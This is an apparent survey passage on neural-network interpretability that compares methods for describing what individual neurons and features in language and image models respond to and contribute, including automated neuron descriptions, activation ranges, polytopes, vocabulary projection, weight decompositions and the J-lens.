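Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because each dataset covers only a small region of BERT's space and nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Some of these patterns were more general. They held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is small but far above chance for four datasets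 at once.

Their "neurons" were coordinates of the layer's output, whose axes have no special status in theory. That random directions did equally well is therefore unsurprising, and doesn't show that feed-forward neurons are equally arbitrary. The warning about datasets applies to any unit that researchers interpret from its strongest activations.

Feature scores can change even between samples from the same dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features in two language models while varying the texts, the random sample of activating examples, the wording and the model that wrote the explanations. In Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in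 one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The overlap by simulation score was equally poor between the Pile and C4. A feature specific to one kind of text may score differently on another, but that doesn't explain this result, because both datasets are general text collections.

Learned accounts also need to be retrained from a different random start. If two transcoders for the same layer find different features, those features depend partly on the training run. In one test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, only about 9,800 of 32,000 transcoder features had a close match in a second run. The lack of a match is a reason not to treat a feature as part of the model, but a match doesn't prove that the feature is right, since two runs can produce the same error.

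### Comparing rankings without a known answer

Several methods rank neurons by how strongly they represent a concept such as nouns, but nobody knows the correct ranking. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) supports Antverg and Belinkov's objection to judging a ranking by a probe's accuracy. When the probe used 30 BERT neurons per part of speech, its accuracy was 95% with the best method's neurons and 81% with random ones. With 100 neurons, the figures were 98% and 92%.

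They proposed scoring each method by how well its top neurons agree with those of the other methods instead. The overlap between two lists of top neurons is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, so {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote first combines the other methods' lists, giving more points to neurons ranked higher, and then measures the method's overlap with the combined list. As in Antverg and Belinkov's work, the neurons are coordinates of layer outputs.

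| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, elastic-net penalty | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, penalty on absolute weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Linear probe, penalty on squared weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Bell-curve probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Methods can agree and still be wrong, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby". Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty. A new method that found important neurons the others all missed would get a low score. Still, the method without a probe came first, despite the number of probes in the vote. The top and bottom of the table also broadly match the results of Antverg and Belinkov's interventions, which are better evidence than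 the vote because they changed the model's behaviour.

### Calibrated concept profiles

In November, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposed building many of these safeguards into the measurement. To find the neurons that respond to a Python construct such as the `for` loop, the method generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains `for` loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in comments and strings, and set C is ordinary code. The surrounding names, nesting and length vary at rates measured in a corpus of 253,398 Python files.

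For each neuron, Wilam converts an activation x into

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's average and spread on set C at the same kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. If a neuron averages 3 on loops and 2 on the other uses, and its usual spread is 0.5, its entry is 2. Subtracting set B removes whatever the neuron does in response to the word alone, much as a control task does for a probe.

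Wilam then generates the prompts again with the same code structures but new surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the unit of noise for later comparisons. Two of the nine checks that follow must pass before anyone interprets the profile. The real profile must be larger than nearly all those obtained by shuffling the labels A and B, and nearly all those obtained by comparing two halves of the same set. The other seven checks measure how much the profile depends on choices such as prompt length.

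On the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, all 31 constructs that Wilam could test passed both required checks. Across 188 constructs, the two versions of a profile had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. The similarity was still about 0.71 in an untrained copy of the model, so a repeatable profile does not by itself show that the model has learned anything. Wilam also zeroed the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for a construct and measured the loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of pretraining, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, and the difference was positive for 14 of 16 constructs.

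The results still depend on the prompts and on the definition of ordinary behaviour. Changing the mix of surroundings moved the typical profile by 2.3 times the noise unit, and dividing positions into coarser kinds changed which neurons the method selected. For `for` and seven other compound statements, sets A and B also differed in the nearby constructs, so these profiles partly reflect the neighbouring code. Wilam has tested the method on only one model and one programming language. The method also needs a named concept to start from, so it can't reveal that a neuron responds to something nobody included in the prompts.

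## Can a neuron be described by the inputs that activate it?

To build a concept profile, researchers start from a concept and look for the neurons that respond to it. More often, they start from a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it, and try to describe what those inputs have in common. The description can be a single phrase, a weighted list of concepts or a separate concept for each range of activation. Some researchers describe which neurons are active together instead of describing single neurons.

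To compare these approaches, suppose a ReLU neuron in a language model activates on text about tennis and, less strongly, on text about law courts.

| Passage about | Share of text | Average activation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Law courts | 5% | 3 | 0.8 |
| A lawsuit between tennis players | almost none | 5.5 | small |
| Anything else | 94% | 0 | 0 |

### One concept per neuron

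In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the simplest kind of description. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, they gave GPT-4 the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly, with each token listed next to its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the passages had in common. It also made the activation predictions used to compute the explanation's simulation score.

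Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variance. Over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of them "not very interesting". A neuron can score low because it has no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4's failures account for at least some of the low scores, because people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4's own scores rose when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

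In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce improved most steps of this method and described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so each got one description for its most positive activations and another for its most negative ones. The two descriptions can be related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations were on passages about the Pacific Northwest, while some of its most positive ones were on passages about the East Coast and the eastern Sierra.

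Choi and colleagues gave their explainer model 10 to 20 passages with the most active tokens marked, which worked better than listing every token's activation. The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a second model, trained to predict activations from descriptions, scored each one on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. The researchers kept the description with the highest score. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to the letters "ab" rather than the idea of stability.

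On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could see the scores and revise. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, while the automatic method cost about 4.6 cents. When Choi and colleagues used an ordinary Llama model without special training to do the scoring, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The absolute scores therefore depend on the model that makes the predictions, so one can't compare 0.61 directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, which also came from a different network and different texts.

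A neuron's description can include more than one concept. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to separate the patterns a polysemantic neuron responds to. In three open models, its explanations predicted activations better than explanations written in a single pass. But the method still describes a neuron by the texts that activate it strongly. Choi and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their own descriptions may not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

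The strongest activations of the invented neuron would all be on tennis, so its description would be "tennis". That description would score close to 1 on a test made up mostly of the neuron's strongest activations. But text about law courts is five times as common as text about tennis and accounts for 65% of the neuron's total activation. Even on ordinary text, the description "tennis" would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the real activations, because large activations influence a correlation most.

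### A weighted sum of concepts

Weak activations could be harmless noise. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated (set to zero) each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50, one at a time. They treated each channel, which applies the same reading weights at every position in the image, as a neuron. For each of 50,000 images, they measured how much each ablation changed the network's accuracy and loss. They then ranked the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of these changes, from the highest activation down.

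| Images included, strongest activation first | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 contributes nearly eight times as much to a neuron's effect as an average image, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total. Methods that describe a neuron from its top 15 or 100 images therefore leave out nearly all of its effect. Zero ablation may exaggerate how evenly the effect is spread, because it also removes the channel's average contribution. Even allowing for this, a description based on 15 images would be inadequate, because they account for about 0.3% of the effect.

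Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to predict the whole range of activations from several concepts. If P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in input x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

They describe this formula as the inverse of a linear probe because it predicts one neuron from a few concepts, whereas a probe predicts one concept from many neurons. The reversal avoids the noise-cancelling weights that Haufe and colleagues found in decoders. The formula's weights still depend on which concepts are on the list. If "snow" is missing, for example, "ski" and "sled" may get larger weights to make up for it.

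Fitting the formula requires knowing which concepts are in each image. Oikarinen and Weng used either human labels or estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, for about 8,400 concepts. A regression that penalises large weights finds promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when no further concept raises the correlation on held-out images by more than 0.02. The explanations for ResNet-50's last group of layers averaged between four and five concepts.

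Across five image models, the predictions based on SigLIP had average correlations of 0.22 to 0.50 with the real activations. The best earlier method, which gives each neuron one concept, reached 0.05 to 0.23. Part of this improvement came from scoring the explanations with a model closely related to one used to write them. With a less closely related scorer, the correlation for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the earlier method.

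Two of the five models were vision transformers, which have feed-forward neurons like those in language models. Some of these neurons had correlations above 0.9, while others were never active. In the last block of one of the vision transformers, the average correlation was 0.35 for feed-forward neurons and 0.15 for coordinates of the residual stream. This difference fits the argument that only the neurons have a privileged basis.

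Predicting a neuron's activation is easier than reproducing its effect on the network. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in ResNet-50 with ones predicted from their explanations, the explanations scored only 0.07. A score of 1 means the network's loss didn't change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than using the neuron's average activation. The best earlier method scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect much of the remaining gap exists because many neurons have no simple explanation.

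All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), a later comparison of description methods, used human judges but also concentrated on late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. In a language model, the method would need a large list of text concepts and an estimate of which ones apply at each token, since a neuron can be active on one word of a sentence and inactive on the next.

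For the invented neuron, the explanation would be 8 × tennis + 3 × law court. Its predictions would correlate at about 0.98 with the real activations on ordinary text. But on the lawsuit between tennis players, it would predict 8 + 3 = 11, twice the real value of 5.5. In a weighted sum, the effect of one concept can't depend on whether another is present, so the explanation would need a separate term for tennis lawsuits.

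### Different concepts at different strengths

Oikarinen and Weng examined a channel in ResNet-50 that activated most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in strength to describe "neurons" in language models. These "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so the study, like several earlier ones, is about the residual stream, and its results may not hold for feed-forward neurons.

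For each neuron and each concept, such as business news, they calculate the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ over texts with that concept. They then assign the concept the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ,

which contains about 98.8% of the activations if they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations for a single concept were close to normal for more than 99.8% of neurons on four datasets and for 91% on a fifth.

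A coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of contributions from many neurons and attention heads, so a bell curve is unsurprising. The activations of feed-forward neurons are distributed differently; with ReLU, for instance, many are exactly zero.

The distance between the curves matters more than their shape. If the activations for two concepts have the same σ and their averages are 2σ apart, 69% of one concept's activations fall inside the other's range. The share drops below 1% only when the averages are about 5σ apart. Haider and colleagues report limited overlap for the neurons that activate most strongly for a concept, and much more overlap for the rest.

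They tested the ranges by trying to erase one concept at a time. In the second-to-last layer, they chose the neurons with the highest activations for the concept (30% of all neurons in Llama and 50% in GPT-2). They set these neurons to zero either on every text or only when a neuron's activation was inside the concept's range. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the erased concept and on the other concepts in the same dataset.

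| Model and dataset | Erased concept, whole neuron | Erased concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
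| Llama, encyclopaedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The two methods damage the erased concept almost equally, as expected when the range contains nearly all of that concept's activations. The damage to other concepts tests whether each concept has its own range in these neurons. Using ranges reduced that damage in every row, and little remained in GPT-2, which had been fine-tuned on these tasks. In Llama, which was only given a few examples in its prompt, the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points, which is hard to reconcile with each concept having its own range.

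Range-limited erasure also did less harm to Llama's general performance. Erasing news topics raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole neurons and to 8.0 with ranges. Some of this difference may be because the range method changes fewer activations. A control that zeroed equally many activations at random would show how much the choice of range contributes.

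This method suits the invented neuron well because its ranges for tennis (6 to 10) and law courts (1 to 5) don't overlap. One could erase the response to tennis without affecting the response to law courts. The lawsuit between tennis players activates the neuron at 5.5, which is in neither range, although the lawsuit involves both concepts.

### Regions of input space

An activation range describes a single neuron, but what that neuron's activation means may also depend on the other neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that a network be described by the sets of inputs that activate the same combination of neurons. One of their reasons is that the meaning of a direction can change with its strength in a network with nonlinearities. When they scaled up an image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar,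 without changing their direction, the classifier labelled the picture a cheetah.

In a ReLU layer, each neuron divides the input space in two with a flat boundary, and is active on one side and zero on the other. Together, the boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are always active, so the layer just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Each polytope has a code, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Black and colleagues usually work with codes that cover several layers.

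Suppose the invented neuron's layer has one other neuron, which is active only on text about courts and lawsuits. Tennis then has the code 10, law courts have 11, and most other text has 00. The first neuron is active on both tennis and law, but their codes differ, so separating them doesn't require a threshold on its activation strength. In this account, a polysemantic neuron can have several meanings because it is active in several regions, each of which may have only one meaning. The lawsuit between tennis players shares the code 11 with other legal text, so distinguishing it from that text would take more neurons.

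Black and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 small and the image classifier InceptionV1. In GPT-2, they grouped tokens by the similarity of their codes, ignoring how strong the activations were. Many groups had a clear theme, such as "http" and "https" in an early layer or different terms for patients in medical trials in a later one. But most of the directions they found in the activations with a standard method also had a single meaning, so regions may add less than the argument about nonlinearity suggests.

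They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. To measure density, they counted the neurons whose state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In InceptionV1, the density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

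Another prediction was only partly right. If boundaries mark where a direction changes meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues did find a dense layer of boundaries when they scaled activations down, but when they scaled them up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries.

The main practical difficulty is the number of regions. 40 ReLU neurons can divide a space of 40 or more dimensions into 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 1.1 trillion, and one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. Grouping similar codes makes the number manageable, but each input then belongs to only one group. A text that combines several features needs a group for that combination, and 20 features that can each be present or absent form over a million combinations. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a way to break the regions down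 into features that can be understood separately.

Current language models also lack the sharp boundaries that the method assumes. GELU and Swish pass gradually from inactive to active, and a gated neuron can be active with a positive or negative value. Mathematicians have extended the theory to smooth nonlinearities by blurring the boundaries. Black and colleagues left open how to include attention, which makes the activations at different tokens interact.

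### What the activations leave out

Descriptions based on activations cover when a neuron is active, but its effect also depends on its output vector. Suppose the invented neuron's output vector makes "court" more likely as the next word. That word is common in text about both tennis and law, so the same prediction is useful for two concepts that seemed unrelated. None of the descriptions above would reveal this connection. The phrase "tennis" covers only one of the two situations, and tennis and law are separate concepts in the weighted sum and the ranges.

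The polytope account comes closest to including a neuron's effect, because the fixed matrix for each region depends on the output vectors of the active neurons. But the codes used to group regions record only which neurons are active. Ablation, as in Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, can show that a neuron matters on certain inputs, but not what it adds to the residual stream.

The inputs that activate a neuron may also be much clearer than what it contributes. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer whose feed-forward units were meant to be easy to interpret. Most of them responded selectively, but only about half had an output that corresponded to a recognisable category of words.

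If the invented neuron's output vector pointed the opposite way, the neuron would make "court" less likely in the same passages. Its activations would not change, and neither would the phrase, the weights, the ranges or the codes for its layer.

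## Can a neuron be described by its weights?

The invented neuron for tennis and law courts makes "court" more likely by adding its output vector to the residual stream. That vector and the reading weights, which determine when the neuron activates, stay fixed once training ends, so a researcher can examine both without running the model on any text. A description based on weights therefore doesn't depend on a choice of texts, but it requires a way to translate long lists of numbers into words.

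### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory with one entry per neuron. The neuron's reading weights are the entry's key, and the neuron's output vector is the entry's value. The better the stream matches a key, the more of that entry's value the layer adds. Many entries usually match at once, so the layer returns a weighted sum of their values.

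To find out what the keys (the neurons' input weights) match, Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the examples. In lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In upper layers more of them concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns for most random directions, which weakens the result.

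To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues used the matrix U that turns the final stream into a score for every token. Applying it to a single output vector o gives

scores = U o,

and the highest scores belong to the tokens the neuron promotes. This is vocabulary projection. If the key-value account is right, the promoted token should often be the one that follows the text matching the key. They compared each value's top token with the word that actually followed the neuron's most activating example. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are clearly related, though the top token is still wrong in more than 96% of cases. A single neuron also rarely determines what its layer predicts. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons.

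Other researchers went further and treated particular neurons as stores of facts, which they could edit to change what a model says about a country's capital, for example. In 2024, Niu, Liu and colleagues objected to this in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They showed that the same editing methods also work on grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, so editing a fact successfully doesn't show that the edited neurons store knowledge in particular. The edits also often shifted probabilities without changing the model's preferred answer.

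Niu and colleagues also tested whether edited models could apply a new fact to related questions. A model that has learned that a country has a new capital should also name that country when asked what the new city is the capital of. Edited models often failed such tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that the weights store complex patterns that help to produce factual statements, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. Their objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of keys and values, but it means we can't infer that a neuron stores the capital of Canada just because it promotes *Ottawa*.

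### Neurons that predict one word

Vocabulary projection is easiest to interpret when an output vector points strongly towards one token. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for such cases by scoring each neuron as

s = the largest value of o · eₜ over all tokens t,

where eₜ is the vector for token t. In GPT-2 Large, the best-scoring neuron for a token was usually in one of the last layers. They therefore chose the top 40 neurons in each of the last five layers, including ones for "number", "only" and "together".

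To find out when a neuron promotes "number", Neo and colleagues used its reading weights. An attention head adds its output to the stream, so the dot product of that output with the neuron's reading weights measures how much the head helps to activate the neuron. One head activated the "number" neuron in rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another activated it for identification numbers, as in "passport number". The neuron promotes "number" in both cases, although its activations alone might suggest two meanings.

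Most heads were harder to explain. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head contributed and then used it to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The method also starts from prompts that activate the neuron strongly, so it doesn't cover weaker activations.

In the first layer, researchers can learn more from the reading weights, because the stream there contains little besides the tokens' starting vectors and the output of one attention step. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that certain first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small approximately compute a linear summary of the surrounding text. With the weights and one calibration text, a researcher can work out which features of the context would raise or lower a neuron's activation. One neuron found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.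 The method doesn't require a neuron to activate on the calibration text, so it can find neurons that would otherwise require a search through a large corpus.

### What the gate selects

The key-value account assumes one key per neuron, while a gated neuron has two vectors of reading weights, the gate weights g and the linear weights u. When the gate reading is well above zero, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is close to the product of the two readings. That product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

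(g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²].

A large positive activation requires an input with a large component along g + u and a small one along g − u. A large negative activation requires the reverse. Because the formula squares these components, it alone would also allow a large positive activation for an input pointing opposite to g + u. The gate excludes this case because the input's components along g and u are then both negative, which makes Swish close to zero.

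The toy neuron from the first section has g = (1, 0.5, 0) and u = (0.5, 0, −1), so g + u is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and g − u is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

| Input x | (g + u) · x | (g − u) · x | Product of the readings | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.88 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the gate is open and the product approximates the real activation fairly well. In the third row, the gate is nearly closed and the real activation is about a quarter of the product.

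Shabalin and Piotrowski use this derivation to split every gated neuron into two units. The positive unit responds to g + u and adds o to the stream, and the negative unit responds to g − u and subtracts o. If g and u have the same length, g + u and g − u are perpendicular, so the two units can respond to unrelated things. This helps explain why Choi and colleagues needed separate descriptions for a neuron's most positive and most negative activations. It also means some apparent polysemanticity comes from counting two units as one.

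Replacing two vectors with their sum loses the separate reading along each one. Suppose g and u are perpendicular and two inputs both score 6 along g + u. For the first input, each reading is 3, and the activation is about 8.6. For the second, the gate reading is 6 and the linear reading is 0, so the activation is 0. The neuron requires both readings, but one strong reading can give the same sum as two moderate ones.

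Gerstner and Schütze found that this requirement is common. In many neurons, g and u are nearly perpendicular yet seem to represent the same concept, a property they call double checking. Such a neuron activates strongly only when two independent signs of the concept are present, which should make false positives rarer.

### Six ways of changing what a neuron reads

Weights can also show how a neuron's output relates to what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. They treat two directions as unrelated if their similarity is between −0.5 and 0.5. Reversing both u and o leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the similarity matters for u and o, but only its absolute value matters for g and o. These distinctions give six classes of neuron.

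The table relates the neuron to two directions in the residual stream. One represents that the next word is likely to be "review", and the other that it is likely to be a verb.

| Class | u and o | g and o | What a typical neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same | Aligned | Detects "review" and adds more of it |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Detects "review" and subtracts it |
| Conditional enrichment | Same | Unrelated | If a verb is expected, strengthens the evidence for or against "review" |
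| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | If a verb is expected, weakens the evidence for or against "review" |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Detects "review" and adds it if a verb is expected, or subtracts it if not |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Adds something other than what it detects |

The toy neuron's output vector is (0, 1, −2). Its similarity is 0.8 with u and 0.2 with g, so it is a conditional enrichment neuron. For the first input in the table above, the linear reading is 1.5 and the neuron's output raises it by 5.3. For the second, the reading is −0.5 and the output lowers it by 1.8. For the third, the gate is slightly negative and the effect reverses, so the output raises the linear reading of −1.5 by 0.8. Gerstner and Schütze point out that every conditional enrichment or depletion neuron reverses in this way when the gate reading is weakly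 negative.

They classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A large share of the neurons changed a direction they also read. In all 12 models, the typical similarity between u and o was positive in the first layers and negative in the last ones. Enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion.

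Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons build up information about the things mentioned in a text, which is thought to be one of the first steps in recalling a fact. Late depletion neurons may then sharpen the prediction by removing alternatives. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for the first suggestion. They searched seven models for neurons that activated consistently across varied prompts about the same person or thing. In every model, the best candidates were mostly in early layers, although nothing in the architecture requires this.

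The classes take little compute because they need only the weights, but they are coarse. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this is far from chance, but the output can still differ from the input. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and adds "Dublin" might count as an enrichment neuron because the two directions are similar, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. The class also doesn't show how often the neuron activates or whether later layers use what it adds.

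### Splitting one neuron's weights

Many weight vectors give high scores to several unrelated groups of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate these groups using a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how far the extremes of a distribution stand out from the rest. If z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the average and spread of all the scores, then

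kurtosis = the average of [(z − μ) / σ]⁴.

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that raises ten tokens equally and leaves the others unchanged has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that raises half the tokens and lowers the other half equally has a kurtosis of 1.

Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether high kurtosis is a sign that a neuron has a single clear meaning. An earlier study had identified neurons in two models whose output vectors strongly promote one concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. High kurtosis also comes from training, since it rose sharply early in the pretraining of a third model.

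Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of U v) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens. The second keeps v close to w, so the search can't drift to an unrelated direction with high kurtosis. λ sets the balance between them. Once the search has found a direction, ROTATE hides the tokens that stand out in it and starts again, up to 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions vocabulary channels.

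Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it and split their gate weights into channels, a step that requires no text. To test each channel, they had a language model describe it from its top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, then write 40 new examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the fitting examples.

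For comparison, they took the features of existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) most aligned with the same weights. The table gives the share of channels or features that passed. For the SAE features, it uses the better result from two ways of describing them.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
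| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the test. The test is also easier to pass than its 5% significance threshold suggests, because the random baseline passed 17 to 25% of the time instead of the expected 5% or so. The comparison with SAEs is somewhat uneven because those SAEs learned to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose weights. Two simpler methods that work directly on the weights did no better than chance in Gemma.

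On a second measure, how much of a neuron's activation range the channels explain, ROTATE scored 0.49 to 0.60, the better SAE method 0.41 to 0.49, and the random baseline 0.20. Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the weights, which reduced the neuron's response to the matching texts and largely preserved its response to others. This is better evidence that the channels are separate parts of what the neuron does.

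Together, a neuron's 50 channels reproduced the direction of its original weight vector, w, with a similarity above 0.95. This figure is less impressive than it seems, because the method keeps every channel close to w. If 50 directions each had a similarity of only 0.4 with w and were otherwise unrelated, their sum would also have a similarity of about 0.95 with w.

After the channel descriptions were merged into one description per neuron, the merged descriptions won two to three times as many direct comparisons as descriptions based on activating texts. Part of this advantage may come from combining evidence from weights and activating texts, since the channel descriptions draw on both. The comparisons also used layers where the weights are well aligned with the vocabulary. A neuron that tracks something no single word describes, such as the position in a line, would be harder to describe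 this way in any layer.

### Following an output through later layers

Vocabulary projection treats an output vector as if it went straight to the model's final step. But a neuron in an early layer may have most of its effect through later layers, which take its output as input and add something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that accounts for these indirect effects.

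A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For the J-lens, the first vector is the stream at layer l and the second is the stream at the final layer. Averaging this matrix over many texts and positions gives J̄ₗ. The readout for a neuron's output vector is then

scores = U J̄ₗ o.

In an invented example, the stream has two numbers, and the score for "court" is the second number. A neuron's output vector is (1, 0), so vocabulary projection gives "court" a score of 0. If later layers add 0.8 times the first number to the second, a change of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.8) by the final layer. The J-lens includes this indirect effect, so it gives "court" a score of 0.8.

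Averaging can also hide effects. If later layers add 0.8 times the first number in half of all contexts and subtract the same amount in the other half, the average is zero. The J-lens then gives "court" no score, although the neuron affects it every time. Some positions also produce very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, a modified version that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns how to weight the groups. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups with poor readouts. The new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

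The J-lens can also miss information present in the stream. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about moving through a grid. At the positions where the lens gave direction words the most probability, a linear probe predicted the model's next move with 80% accuracy. Choosing the direction word that the lens ranked highest gave 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The lens was good at showing where information about direction was present, but not at identifying the direction. This result concerns whole activations, but it suggests that a word's absence from the readout of an output vector is also weak evidence that the neuron contributes nothing related to that word.

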